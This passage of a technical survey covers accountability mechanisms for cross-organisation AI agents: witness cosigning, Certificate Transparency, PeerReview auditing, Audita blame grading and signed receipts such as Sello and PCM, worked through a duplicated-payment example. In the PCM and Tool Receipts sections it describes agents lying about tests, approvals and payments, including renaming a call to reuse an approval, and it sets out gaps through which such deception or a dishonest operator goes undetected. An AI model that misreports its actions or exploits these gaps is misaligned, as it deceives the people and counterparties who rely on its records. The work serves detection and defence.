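However, with only five honest witnesses, a threshold of five means that none of them can be offline. Meiklejohn and colleagues derive the same threshold and calculate that, at this ratio of faulty witnesses, every honest witness would have to be online all the time, which they consider unrealistic. With two more witnesses (N = 9 and f = 2), the threshold rises to six, but there are seven honest witnesses, so one can be offline. G could instead require signatures from all seven original witnesses. It would then be safe even if six of them were faulty,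 but any one of them could halt the log.

A dishonest node A can also stop its own log from advancing. If it sends one version to three honest witnesses and the other to the remaining two, and the faulty witnesses stay silent, neither version gets the five witnesses it needs. The honest witnesses won't switch versions, so the log can't advance. This mostly harms the firm, because B and G will stop accepting its checkpoints.

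The calculation assumes that B and G use the same seven witnesses. If the firm could persuade B and G to accept different groups of witnesses, it could give each group its own log. Meiklejohn and colleagues leave changes to the set of witnesses for future research. Witnesses must also keep a record of what they have signed. A witness restored from last week's backup might sign a conflicting checkpoint by mistake, and it counts as faulty for the threshold.

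### Certificate Transparency

The largest test of these ideas is on the web. When a browser connects to a website, it checks a certificate, signed by a certificate authority (CA), which states that a given key belongs to that site. Browsers trust hundreds of CAs, and any of them can sign a false certificate for any site. Certificate Transparency, which all the major browsers support, therefore requires certificates to go into public, append-only Merkle tree logs.

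A CA sends a new certificate to a log, which replies with a signed promise to include it, usually within 24 hours. Browsers generally accept a certificate only if it comes with such promises from at least two logs. Website owners, or companies they hire, act as monitors and search the logs for certificates the owner never requested. Such monitoring exposed false certificates from Symantec, then a large CA.

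A dishonest log can defeat monitors by showing them a different tree from the one it shows browsers, or by promising to include a certificate and never doing so. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026) examines what the system guarantees when CAs, logs and monitors may all be corrupt. It uses Tamarin, a program that either finds an attack on a model of a protocol or proves that none exists. The analysis assumes that the attacker controls the network but can't break the cryptography, and that Merkle proofs work.

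Treitz tests for accountability. If a browser accepts a false certificate, can the system identify everyone who caused this, without blaming anyone innocent? And if a certificate that a browser accepted is missing from a log after the deadline, can the system identify the log responsible? The analysis covers ordinary Certificate Transparency and two additions:

| Variant | Can it identify the CA behind a false certificate? | Can it identify a log that hides an entry? |
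|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Certificate Transparency | Only if the logs and the monitor are honest | No |
| Auditing: browsers send certificates and the logs' promises to a monitor | Yes, if the monitor is honest | Yes, if the monitor is honest |
| Gossip: browsers send checkpoints to a monitor | Only if the logs and the monitor are honest | Yes, if the monitor is honest |

None of the three stops a dishonest log from hiding an entry. At best they identify the log afterwards.

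Gossip falls short because the browsers share checkpoints but not the certificate itself. A monitor that receives a checkpoint can prove that the log has equivocated, but it can't tell whether the certificate was false or whether a CA did anything wrong. In the purchase example, B and G could likewise exchange checkpoints to prove that the firm kept two logs, but they would need other evidence to show whether the manager had withdrawn his approval.

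Auditing gives the strongest result, and Chrome has implemented it. But only the browsers of users who opt in report certificates, they report only a random sample, and the only monitor belongs to Google. The guarantee covers only the certificates that someone audits. If browsers audit each certificate with probability p and the attacker sends out n false ones, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1% and n is 100, the chance is about 63%.

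The proof also fails if the monitor notices a false certificate and doesn't report it. Treitz sketches a remedy in which the monitor signs a statement of what it has seen and the browser stores that statement. In the model, this makes the monitor accountable too, but nobody has developed it into a full proposal.

For everyone else, the system still relies on honest logs. Browsers trust seven or eight logs, and an attacker who controlled any two could supply the required promises. With seven logs, at least six must therefore be honest, or at least not collude.

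### A general standard for transparency logs

In June 2026 the IETF extended the idea beyond web certificates. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines the Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) architecture. Unlike the individual drafts for agent logs, it is a published standard, RFC 9943, with IETF consensus. Its use cases come from software supply chains, such as a supplier's statement about a program's components, but the format accepts signed statements about almost anything.

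An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which keeps the log. The service must check the issuer's signature, apply its published registration policy and add the statement to the log before it releases a receipt. The receipt is a signed inclusion proof that anyone with the service's public key can check offline. It differs from a receipt that a counterparty such as the bank signs for an action, although a bank could publish its receipts to such a log. If an order is confidential, the firm can register a statement that contains only its hash.

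The standard specifies the format of signed statements, a thin wrapper for receipts, and the registration steps. The service must also record its registration policies in the log, so that an auditor can repeat the checks it applied when it registered a statement.

Birkholz and colleagues require that everyone with access to the log see the same statements in the same order, but they don't prescribe a method for preventing equivocation. An operator may use trusted hardware, consensus protocols, cryptographic evidence or a combination of these, and may also choose the data structure. Receipts must support inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional. B could therefore hold a valid SCITT receipt for the firm's order and still not know whether the service shows the bank the same log. B would have to find out how that particular service prevents a split view.

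### One history, true or false

If G accepts a checkpoint with five cosignatures, B cannot have accepted a conflicting one, provided no more than two witnesses are faulty. The cosignatures don't show that the entries are true, since the witnesses receive only hashes. Even witnesses that receive the full statement can check only some of it. Syta and colleagues expect them to catch a wildly wrong timestamp, for example, but note that perhaps only the CA can verify whether a key belongs to the name on a certificate.

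G also cannot determine whether the log is complete, as the duplicated payment showed. To find the missing payment, somebody has to compare A's entries with the messages A sent.

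## Nodes that audit each other's logs

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) presents a way for machines with different owners to make this comparison routinely. Each node logs every message it sends or receives. A few other nodes regularly fetch the log, compare it with what the node's partners received, and rerun the node's software to check whether the node behaved as it should. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, by the same three researchers, describes the aim as settling "he-said-she-said situations", in which two nodes accuse each other of failing.

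PeerReview calls the nodes that do the checking "witnesses". Here they are called auditing nodes, because they read the whole log, whereas W1 to W7 read only checkpoints. In the purchase example, two accounting firms run auditing nodes R1 and R2, which audit A, B and G.

### From a signed message to a proof

A PeerReview log is a hash chain in which each entry has a sequence number s_k, a type t_k (such as SEND or RECV) and some content c_k:

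h_k = H(h_(k-1), s_k, t_k, H(c_k))

When A instructs G to pay €4,800, the two nodes do the following:

1. A adds a SEND entry with the instruction to its log and computes h_k.
2. A sends G the instruction, together with h_(k-1), s_k and a signature on s_k and h_k.
3. G computes h_k from the instruction and h_(k-1), and checks the signature. If the signature is wrong, G discards the message. Otherwise it adds a RECV entry to its own log.
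4. G replies with an acknowledgement, which contains a signed hash of G's log up to and including the RECV entry.

Each side now has the other's signature on a hash that covers the instruction. A can't later produce a log that omits the instruction, and G can't deny having received it. G also can't invent an instruction from A, because a RECV entry is valid only with the sender's signed hash.

G then forwards A's signed hash to R1 and R2. From time to time, R1 takes the earliest and latest of A's signed hashes it has collected and asks A for every log entry between them. All the other hashes A signed in that period must fit into the chain. If A left out a payment instruction, or kept one log for the supplier and another for the bank, at least one hash won't fit, and A's signature on it is the proof.

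R1 also looks through A's log for signed hashes that A received from other nodes, and forwards them to those nodes' auditors. Without this step, A could protect a dishonest partner by not reporting the partner's messages.

R1 then replays the log by starting its own copy of A's approved software (the reference implementation) from a snapshot in the log and feeding it the recorded inputs. If its outputs differ from the recorded ones, A did not run the approved software correctly. R1 can send the relevant part of the log and A's signed hash to any other party, who can repeat the replay instead of relying on R1's result.

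The replay can miss faults like the duplicated payment. A's log would now contain both instructions, even though the harness received only one reply, so an auditor could see that A had sent two. But the approved harness contains the retry code, so R1's copy would also resend the instruction after getting no reply. The outputs would match, and A would pass. G would pass too if its approved software had no duplicate detection. PeerReview enforces only the letter of a protocol, which Haeberlen and colleagues distinguish from its spirit.

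### Exposure and suspicion

In PeerReview, nodes mark another node as exposed if they have proof that it misbehaved, and as suspected if it has failed to acknowledge a message or answer a request for its log. Suspicion ends when the node responds, but exposure is permanent.

The guarantees depend on three definitions. A node is detectably faulty if it breaks the protocol in a way that causally affects a correct node, and detectably ignorant if it never acknowledges a message that a correct node sent. A faulty node's accomplices with respect to a bad message are the nodes that send further messages because of it.

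The detection guarantee has two parts. (Haeberlen and colleagues call it completeness, but it is not the same as having a record of every action.)

- Eventually, every correct node suspects every detectably ignorant node forever.
- If a node is detectably faulty with respect to a message, then eventually every correct node exposes, or suspects forever, some faulty accomplice of that node with respect to that message.

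The accuracy guarantee protects honest nodes:

- No correct node suspects another correct node forever.
- No correct node ever exposes another correct node.

The second part of PeerReview's detection guarantee ensures that at least one faulty node will be caught, but not necessarily the one that started the fault. Suppose A sends G an instruction that A's approved software would never produce, and G hides the instruction but tells B that the payment has gone through. PeerReview might catch only G, the accomplice, while A goes undetected for the time being.

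Eventual detection also has no deadline. Haeberlen and colleagues say that accountability alone is not enough when a fault does damage that can't be undone, such as a cash machine dispensing money. A payment gateway has much the same problem.

### The assumptions, tested on the purchase

These guarantees hold only if the software is deterministic, the auditors have a copy of it, each node has an honest auditor or is itself honest, messages eventually arrive, and nobody can forge an honest node's signature. (They also need a sound hash function, which is the least of the firm's worries.)

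Deterministic software produces the same outputs from the same starting state and inputs. A harness can come close if it logs the time of each event and the seeds of its random number generators. A language model usually can't, since the same prompt may get a different answer. The firm could avoid this problem by treating the model's reply as an input and auditing only the harness.

R1 could then check that the harness correctly carried out a request to pay €4,800, but not that the model made the request. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for external inputs in general, giving the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. If the model vendor also ran a PeerReview node, its signature would stop A from inventing replies. Rerunning the model is a separate, harder problem.

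The auditors also need the current version of the firm's harness, and its log. *Practical accountability for distributed systems* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel) notes that administrators of different parts of a system may be business competitors and reluctant to share information. The firm may not want an outsider to read its prompts and other suppliers' prices. PeerReview lets the firm leave sensitive components out of the audited software, but then nobody checks what those components do.

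For each node, either the node itself or at least one of its auditing nodes must be correct. If A, R1 and R2 are all dishonest, the auditors can ignore A's faults. But dishonest auditors can't frame an honest A, because a proof against A needs A's signature and must hold up when someone else replays the log. One honest auditor is therefore enough, though two accounting firms that rely on the same software or hosting company may fail together.

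The next assumption is that a message between two correct nodes gets through if the sender repeats it often enough. Suppose G stops answering after A sends the payment instruction. A gives the instruction to R1 and R2, which forward it to G. If G still doesn't acknowledge it, they mark G as suspected, and B does the same when it next collects the open challenges from them. B can refuse to deal with G until G answers.

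If G only crashed, it can acknowledge the instruction when it restarts, which ends the suspicion. If G is stalling, it can stay silent indefinitely. The other nodes will keep suspecting it, but nobody can prove that it received the instruction. If an honest G lost its connection permanently, the other nodes would suspect it forever, because the assumption behind the accuracy guarantee would no longer hold.

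Nodes can't keep their logs forever, and Haeberlen and colleagues suggest keeping them for months. Once the log entries behind a suspicion are deleted, the suspected node may become trusted again. But an exposed node stays exposed, because the proof against it remains valid without the rest of the log.

Someone who steals A's private key can sign a second history, and R1 will correctly conclude that A's key signed two conflicting logs. If the firm blames a thief, PeerReview offers no way to check this claim.

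Some faults go undetected even when every assumption holds. Suppose A secretly sends B the prices that rival suppliers have offered. If neither node logs the message and it doesn't affect anything B later sends to an honest node, G, R1 and R2 have the same evidence as if A had never sent the prices. Haeberlen and colleagues argue that such a fault has little practical relevance, because the faulty nodes behave correctly as far as the honest ones can observe. That is reasonable for a network protocol but less reassuring for a firm whose agent leaks confidential prices, especially if the supplier's salespeople can use them in a phone call.

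### Tests and costs in 2007

Haeberlen and colleagues added PeerReview to a network file server, a system for streaming video between users' computers, and a peer-to-peer email service called ePOST. They had to make the software deterministic, which for the file server required a 467-line change to the Linux kernel, partly because the file system chose at random where to put data on the disk.

In one test, an ePOST node stored an object and went offline. Ten seconds later, another node requested the object, and the three faulty nodes that held the copies replied that it did not exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false replies, even though the two honest nodes were never online at the same time.

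Another test added a freeloader to a group of 100 video clients. When it refused to forward any video, the others stopped sending it video. When it forwarded video only after its auditors had challenged it, it still received most of the stream in time, but it had to send more data than if it had cooperated from the start. This is relevant to a slow payment gateway because PeerReview left the freeloader worse off in both cases without ever proving a fault.

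On the file server, the round trip for an empty request rose from 78 microseconds to about 1.6 milliseconds, mostly because of the signatures. That delay makes no difference to an agent that buys filter cartridges. Each server also audited two others, which cut its throughput to about a third, although it could run at almost full speed in short bursts by postponing the audits.

Traffic between auditors was the larger obstacle. With five auditing nodes for each node, an average ePOST node's traffic rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second. The number of messages needed to forward signed hashes from one node's auditors to another's is proportional to the square of the number of auditors per node. If 10% of nodes may be faulty, guaranteeing every node an honest auditor requires a tenth of all nodes to audit each one. Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that ePOST could support only about 130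 nodes on the home broadband of the time.

Accepting a small risk of failure makes this much cheaper. Suppose a fraction φ of the N nodes is faulty and each node gets ψ auditors at random. The chance that a given node's auditors are all faulty is about φ^ψ. To keep the chance of this happening anywhere in the system below P, ψ must be at least:

ψ = ln(1 − (1 − P)^(1/N)) / ln φ

With 1,000 nodes, 10% of them faulty, and P set to one in a million, each node needs only nine auditors instead of 100. Nodes can also forward only a random sample of the signed hashes, which adds a small chance of missing a given fault. With both changes, the estimate for ePOST rose to more than 10,000 nodes. The accuracy guarantee still holds, because too few auditors can let a faulty node go undetected but can't produce proof against a correct one.

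### Trusted network cards

PeerReview's auditors exchange so many hashes because a node may keep more than one log. *TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a network card of the same name that prevents this, so the auditors no longer need the exchange. A small trusted circuit on the card holds secret keys and counters that the rest of the machine cannot read or change.

When A sends a message, the circuit increases a counter and computes a tag:

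tag = HMAC(key; message, counter, device ID)

HMAC is a standard way to build a message authentication code from a hash function. The receiving card recomputes the tag and checks that the counter has the next expected value, so it rejects any message that was altered, repeated or sent out of order. A's card never uses the same counter value for two messages, so A can't put two different entries at the same position in its log.

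The counters are separate for each connection, so A could still send different messages to B and G. To prevent this, A has to generate a single tagged message and send identical copies to every recipient. R1 and R2 still have to replay the log, because the card only tags what the harness gives it.

In Giantsidi and colleagues' tests, the card had three to five times lower latency than software that used the secure areas of ordinary processors, and systems built on the card had up to six times the throughput. Both comparisons are with other trusted hardware, not with PeerReview's original software. The team also used Tamarin, the program from the Certificate Transparency analysis, to prove that the card's protocols have the intended properties.

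This proof assumes that the cards' manufacturer, supply chain and circuit designer are honest. A system designer must also give the cards their shared keys, which is easy in one company's data centre, but the firm, the supplier and the bank would have to agree on someone to do it. Anybody can check PeerReview's signatures, but checking a tag requires the secret key, so a court without a suitable card would have to rely on someone who had one. Giantsidi and colleagues say that their method cannot convert software with non-deterministic specifications, so it doesn't solve the problem with language models.

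### From faulty nodes to degrees of blame

PeerReview checks whether a node departed from its approved software. After an accident involving several AI agents, people usually want to know who was to blame and how much. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) tries to extend PeerReview's protection against false accusation to these judgments of blame. It uses written duties for each agent instead of a reference implementation, which a language model does not have. For the purchasing agent, one duty might be to make at most one payment per approval.

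Every message in Audita includes its author, content, intended effect, references to the earlier messages that prompted it, and a signature. Recipients sign for what they receive. A recorder collects the messages and periodically seals a batch under a Merkle root. Audita certifies messages that pass all the checks and excludes the rest from the verdict. It separately lists any messages that the record refers to but no longer contains.

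An investigator then defines the harmful outcome, such as "G debited more than €4,800 for order 7114", and Audita works backwards from it:

1. It discards messages whose intended effect never happened or played no part in the outcome.
2. It looks for the smallest sets of messages that, if changed, would have prevented the outcome. A message that somebody had a duty to send but didn't can also belong to a set.
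3. It reruns the events with each set changed, and reports the set as a cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by a margin chosen in advance.
4. It checks whether each participant breached a duty.

If X is a set of messages to change, and W is a set that must stay as they were for the test to work, each message in X gets the grade

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

where |X| and |W| are the numbers of messages in the sets. A participant's grade is the highest that any of its messages receives. If two managers had each wrongly approved the second payment, and either approval would have been enough, an investigator would have to remove both to prevent it, so each manager would get 1/2.

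In the actual case, removing the harness's second instruction would have been enough to prevent the duplicate payment, so the harness gets a grade of 1. The model's original request also gets 1, because without it there would have been no payment. If G had a duty to reject duplicates, its failure to do so gets 1 as well. The grades need not add up to 1, because they are not shares of the blame.

Audita finds a participant culpable only if it breached a duty and helped cause the outcome. The model did what it should have, so it is involved but not culpable. Whether A or G is culpable depends on the duties they agreed to beforehand.

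### What Audita proves

The main theorem is that Audita never finds a participant culpable if its certified conduct complied with its duties. This holds even if all the other participants use valid keys to conspire against it and someone later tampers with the sealed record. The duties must be checkable from the participant's own messages, its omissions, and the certified inputs it had, so another participant's accusation does not affect the finding.

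The theorem protects a node from blame, but the node can still be a cause of what went wrong. Suppose the supplier programs B to overcharge whenever an order contains a harmless delivery note, and to cite the note as its reason. Without A's note, B would not have overcharged, so A is a cause and gets a grade of 1. But A broke no duty, and Audita clears it. If the investigators have also declared how B should normally behave, Audita can produce a certificate showing that A became a cause because B departed from that behavior.

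Du and Chen also prove that nobody can secretly clear a guilty participant by deleting sealed messages. Audita reports each grade as a range covering every possibility consistent with the surviving evidence. Deleting messages can widen the range, but its upper end never falls below the grade the full record established, and Audita reports whose messages are missing.

Another theorem shows that no standard based on the record alone can both clear every compliant agent and catch every harmful error. If an agent follows all its duties but makes an honest mistake that causes harm, an auditor must either convict a compliant agent or miss a harmful error. Audita chooses to acquit, as negligence law generally would.

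### How Du and Chen tested it

The first test used a group of language-model agents on school mathematics problems, with deliberately introduced faults. The group consisted of a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers, and a verifier. In 138 of the 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, so a method that identifies only one agent as responsible was bound to be partly wrong.

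Du and Chen measured the total difference between the reported grades and the correct ones. A language model acting as judge had an error of 0.589, and the best rival method had an error of 0.223. Audita had an error of 0.159 without access to the right answers. But with the smallest of the three models tested, that rival had an error of 0.041, compared with 0.111 for Audita.

The second test, CulpaBench, consists of simulated accidents in a robot facility, based partly on 42 public accident records. Audita recovered the correct grades in all five main accident types. It also assigned no blame in 300 accidents that were nobody's fault. The language-model judges named a culprit in every one of these, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

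Both tests score methods against Du and Chen's own definition of responsibility, which gives Audita a large advantage. When they removed the duties from Audita, its error on the mathematics problems rose to 0.408. On Who&When, an outside benchmark of 184 fixed logs that can't be rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the responsible agent 41% of the time, while language-model judges did so 41% to 51% of the time. So there is not much evidence yet that Audita is better at identifying the responsible agent when someone else defines responsibility and the events can't be replayed.

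In all 600 simulated incidents, attackers with valid keys made an innocent participant a full cause of the harm, and Audita never found that participant culpable. Forged messages had no effect on the certified record, but in an unsigned copy they framed an innocent participant in all 450 trials. Du and Chen derived the two valid-key attacks from their own theorems, so the results mainly confirm that the program behaves as the theorems predict. They have not yet tested Audita on physical robots or commercial systems.

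### Which premises carry the result

Du and Chen assume that the system is exactly repeatable, that all influence between participants passes through the recorded channel, and that nobody steals a signing key. The first assumption matters least for the main theorem. Exact grades require repeatability, so Audita uses statistical estimates instead for commercial models that can't be rerun exactly. But even a wrong grade can't make a compliant agent culpable, because culpability also requires a breach.

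The other two matter more. A thief with A's key can send a second payment instruction, and Audita will record it as A's own breach. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination off the record, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility, though it blamed nobody wrongly in 1,200 trials. The result could be worse in the purchase example. If a manager approved a second payment by phone, the record would contain the payment without the approval, and A would appear to have breached its duty. The theorem wouldn't protect A, because it covers only agents whose conduct looks compliant on the record.

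However, the findings on culpability depend mostly on how the duties are defined. The main theorem follows almost directly from requiring a breach before a finding of culpability, and Du and Chen acknowledge that it holds by careful construction. When they kept the facts of the incidents fixed and changed only the standard of duty, the finding on culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. The firm and the bank would therefore have to agree on the duties before the first payment. If the firm could write A's duties alone, it could make them so weak that A would comply whatever it did.

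## Receipts signed by the party that receives the action

Replaying software and grading blame is a lot of work for one €4,800 payment. A receipt is a simpler kind of evidence. G signs a statement of the instruction it received and what it did in response. The firm can't forge a receipt because it doesn't have G's private key, and nobody has to read the rest of A's log to check one. PeerReview's acknowledgements are a basic version that shows G logged the instruction, but not whether it moved the money.

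### Who holds the signing key

Developers call almost any signed record of an agent's action a receipt, whoever signs it. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, compared seven such systems and found that most keep the signing key on the operator's side. In the Agent Passport System, the agent signs its own records. Pipelock signs in a separate process beside the agent, and AgentROA signs at a gateway where traffic leaves the operator's network. Signet is different because the server that receives the call has its own key and signs its response, so both ends sign. (Figuera's comparison table nevertheless lists Signet as having no receiver-side signing, which contradicts the description in the same paper.)

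| Who signs | Example | Who could falsify the record of the payment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Agent Passport System | Anyone who controls the agent |
| The operator's harness or proxy | Pipelock, AgentROA | The operator |
| The receiving service | Sello, Figuera's own design | The bank |
| Both ends | Signet | The bank, but only about an instruction that A really signed |

Signing on the operator's side can still expose false reports by the model. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) has the harness issue a receipt for every tool call it carries out. The receipt contains a MAC over the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output, and the model has no access to the key. If the model reports a payment that never took place, there will be no valid receipt for it. But the firm controls the harness and could issue a receipt for anything. B couldn't check a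 receipt without the secret key, which would also let B forge them.

*Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026), an individual IETF draft that expires in February 2027, proposes a common format for records signed on the operator's side. The signer is an enforcement point, software beside the agent that applies the operator's policy to each action. It signs the action, its parameters, the outcome and the time, and links the receipts in a hash chain that anyone with the signer's public key can check offline.

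The draft's main novelty is that it hashes the previous line byte for byte as the signer wrote it. Similar formats first convert the record to a standard layout, so two programs that do the conversion differently can get different results when they check whether the chain is intact. Under Sahu's rule, the chain also covers any fields an operator adds, although the signature doesn't. This leaves a small gap, because somebody could change an added field in the newest receipt before the next one is written.

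Sahu wants the records to convince someone who does not trust the operator, but admits that whoever has the key can still re-sign an edited history. In the purchase example, the firm would have the key, so B needs a signature from outside the firm.

### One payment through Sello

Figuera designed Sello for an agent whose owner does not run it. Suppose the firm rents its purchasing agent from a hosting company, which operates node A and could falsify A's log. The firm gives the agent an authorization token, signed by an issuer that G trusts. The token contains the firm's public encryption key and the addresses of the transparency logs it uses.

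When A sends G the token and the payment instruction, G does the following:

1. Check the issuer's signature on the token, and read the firm's encryption key from it.
2. Debit €4,800, or refuse.
3. Write the body of the receipt. It contains an identifier for the agent, the type of action, a SHA-256 hash of the input, another of the output, the result ("success", "error" or "denied") and the time on G's clock.
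4. Encrypt the body with the firm's key, using a standard method called Hybrid Public Key Encryption (HPKE).
5. Sign the encrypted body together with a readable header, which identifies G's key, the log and the hash of the token.
6. Send the result to one of the logs named in the token, which adds it and returns an inclusion proof.

The firm can later retrieve the receipt without help from the hosting company:

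1. Hash its own copy of the token, and ask each log for entries with that hash.
2. Check that the header names the log that returned the entry, and that the inclusion proof leads to a checkpoint cosigned by witnesses.
3. Look up G's public key in a signed registry, and check G's signature.
4. Decrypt the body and read it.

If any of these checks fails, the firm rejects the receipt.

The token contains the encryption key because G has no other safe way to get it. If A could specify the key, an intruder on A could substitute his own, and the firm would get receipts it couldn't read. Replacing the key inside the token would invalidate the issuer's signature.

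The firm also needs the exact payment instruction to make full use of the receipt. If the hosting company hands over a false copy, its hash won't match the one in the receipt. But if the company withholds the instruction, the firm can't read the amount from the hash. The format allows optional fields, where a bank could put the amount and payee.

### Why revocation uses the log's time

Suppose a thief steals G's signing key on 3 June, and the bank revokes it at noon on 5 June. On 9 June, the thief signs a receipt for a payment that never happened and dates it 1 June. If the firm relied on the date in the receipt, it would conclude that G had signed while the key was still valid.

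Sello uses the time the log added the entry, which is 9 June, so the firm rejects the receipt. Genuine receipts that entered the log before noon on 5 June stay valid, so the bank can replace its keys without invalidating its old records.

The thief still has two days in which false receipts will pass, and possibly a third, because owners may keep using a saved copy of the registry for up to 24 hours. The rule can also reject a genuine receipt if G signed it before the revocation but it reached the log afterwards. The rule also depends on the log's timestamps being correct. If the log's operator helped the thief by backdating the entry to 1 June, a cosigned checkpoint from 5 June could expose this, because it would not contain the entry.

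### Costs, privacy and adoption

A Sello receipt is 467 bytes. In Figuera's tests, creating one took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took about 0.28. These figures come from a working laptop with a mock log on the same machine, so they include no network delay. Figuera suggests that services reply to the agent immediately and send the receipt to the log in the background. At the measured speed, the firm could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds.

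Encryption hides the payment from other readers of the log, but the header remains public. If the agent uses one token with both B and G, anyone can see that the same customer deals with both, and how often. Anyone with the token, including the hosting company, can find every entry that uses it. If the firm loses its private key, it can never read its old receipts again. A thief who gets the key can read all of them, because the append-only log keeps every entry.

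An agent that acts without calling any participating service produces no receipts. The log can also withhold receipts. If it returns only ten of the twenty it holds, all ten will pass every check. Even a log that withholds nothing may not find them all, since Rekor, the public log that Sello uses for now, may need extra software to search by token hash.

The biggest obstacle is that G has to agree to take part. When Figuera released the draft in May 2026, no service had adopted Sello, and the paper admits that services had no reason to. Regulators could require receipts, or payment networks could refuse to settle payments without them, but neither had happened.

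### Evidence that arrives with the request

A receipt comes after the payment, but G may require evidence before it moves any money. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes the Proof-Carrying Message protocol, which has the sender attach evidence to the request and does not require a receipt from G.

Suppose A tells G that the manager approved the payment. On A's side, a service called the attesting signer holds all the keys and records the agent's tool calls in a Merkle log that the agent can't write to. The signer signs A's message, which includes the relevant log records and their inclusion proofs. G checks everything offline and marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed.

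The result depends on where a record came from. If the agent's own process reported that a call succeeded, the signer marks the record T1, and T1 records can't prove a claim, however many there are. A T2 record comes from a separate gateway or executor that ran the call itself. The protocol covers only four claims: that tests passed, that a named person approved a call, that the agent reached a host, and that it wrote a file. Payment is not among them, so A can prove that it contacted G but not that G paid B.

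Proving an approval requires three linked records: the approval, the request that the manager answered, and the signer's record of the call. An early draft required only the approval. Because agents name their own calls, an agent could have gotten approval to read a file, named that call "pay-7114-approved", and cited the approval when it requested a payment. G can also require the approved action to match the request exactly, so that an approval for €4,800 can't support a payment of €9,600.

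This would have stopped the duplicated payment if the harness had retried by resending the same message. G would have rejected it, because a receiver that has restarted refuses messages dated before the restart. But if the harness had gotten the signer to sign a new message with the same amount and payee, the old approval would have covered that message too. The firm can prevent this by including a unique payment number in what the manager approves.

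Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages from real runs, of which 712 contained lies:

| Messages | Accepted | Flagged as unproven | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 712 lies | 10 | 76 | 626 |
| 83 honest messages | 69 | 12 | 2 |

The rest mainly tested honest messages with weaker evidence, and true statements in unusual formats. All ten accepted lies used evidence that was genuine but out of date. In five, a test suite had passed and then failed after someone changed the code. In the other five, the agent had written a file and later overwritten it. A message with one claim is 4 to 6 kilobytes and takes about a millisecond to verify, but the sender waits about a second for a checkpoint that covers its records.

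A2A, a common protocol for messages between agents, does not check such claims, so a plain A2A receiver accepted all 712 lies. A model of AP2's payment mandates accepted 504. The comparison with AP2 favours PCM because 450 of the lies concerned tests, hosts and files, which payment mandates were never meant to cover. Ghosh also built the models of AP2 and the other deployed protocols from their specifications, after seeing PCM's results.

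In nearly all the tests, the agent was lying and the signer was honest. This matters to the bank because a firm that runs the signer can invent an approval, and G will mark it as proven. Ghosh acknowledges that everything depends on the signer, and says that a deployment can run it on another host or under separate control. The firm and the bank could use both PCM and Sello, since PCM protects G from a compromised agent at an honest firm, and Sello protects an owner from a dishonest operator if the bank is honest.

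PCM also reveals more to the counterparty. G sees the manager's name and every record that A cites, although A can hide the arguments of its other calls with salted hashes.

### Required and optional receipts

Alshammari and Bahsi (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, consider what someone would need to resolve a dispute months later, when the original systems may be offline or under one party's control. For each message, the parties keep a bundle with the sender's signature, proof that the message is in a log, and a signed checkpoint. The bundle may also contain a witness's signature, evidence of the sender's authority, and a receipt. The verifier accepts it only if every item required by a policy passes.

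In this scheme, a signed receipt states only that the receiver has admitted a particular message for processing under a particular version of its policy. G could issue a receipt for the payment instruction and then never make the payment.

The researchers tested receipts on synthetic medical cases, in which agents order scans, return results and submit insurance claims. They ran 2,000 checks:

- In 400, the bundle was intact, and the verifier accepted every one.
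- In 1,600, the bundle had one of 16 kinds of defect. The verifier rejected 1,500 and accepted 100.

In all 100 cases, a receipt was missing and the policy made receipts optional. An invalid receipt led to rejection even under the optional policy. So if the bank and the firm made receipts optional, a party with an unfavorable receipt would do better to delete it than to alter it.

A log entry can't replace a receipt because a system can log a message without accepting it. In ten cases in a related test, the receiving system logged a message and then refused it because an earlier step in the workflow had not passed verification.

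An earlier version of the verifier had rejected all 17 damaged bundles in its first test, but none of the 17 replaced one piece of valid evidence with another. When Alshammari and Bahsi supported an insurance claim with a genuine result from the same patient's case and examination, but not the result the claim referred to, the verifier accepted the claim all 50 times, and a follow-up gave the same outcome. After they added a signed reference to the exact earlier message, the corrected verifier rejected all 200 substitutions. The equivalent mistake in the purchase would be to accept a genuine approval from an earlier €4,800 payment for the same order.

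Checking an insurance claim took about 0.93 seconds, including program startup. Most of that time was spent reading a shared history of 1,200 checkpoints twice, and without that check the time fell to 0.35 seconds. A typical bundle was 5 to 7 kilobytes. The log and the witness had separate keys but the same administrator, so the tests don't show how well independent organisations would run the scheme.

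### If the bank lies

If G signs a receipt marked "success" but never sends B the money, every check in Sello passes, because a signed statement can be false. The receipt still has some value, since G can't later claim that it refused the instruction.

The firm can discover that the receipt is false only by asking another party. Figuera suggests looking for receipts from all the services involved in an action. B could issue one for the incoming payment, and a missing receipt would be suspicious. But only G can see the debit, and if B and G colluded, their receipts would agree.

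G can also re-sign an old event as if it had happened twice. To counter this, Sello proposes that the owner count receipts as one event if they share the same signing key, token, action type, input hash and output hash, and the same time to the nearest second. But if the harness retried within a second and G gave the same reply both times, the firm would count two real debits as one. G can avoid this by including a new transaction number in each reply, which makes the output hashes differ.

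### If the receipt is lost

In Sello, G writes the receipt after moving the money. If G crashes in between, the payment has no receipt. This could easily happen with the duplicated payment, where G crashed just after the first debit. The firm would then hold one receipt for two debits, and the receipt would appear to confirm the single payment in A's log.

The bank can make this less likely by saving an unsent receipt in the same database transaction as the debit and sending it after a restart. Until the receipt arrives, the firm can't tell whether it has paid, just as with any other missing reply.

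### If the owner runs the agent

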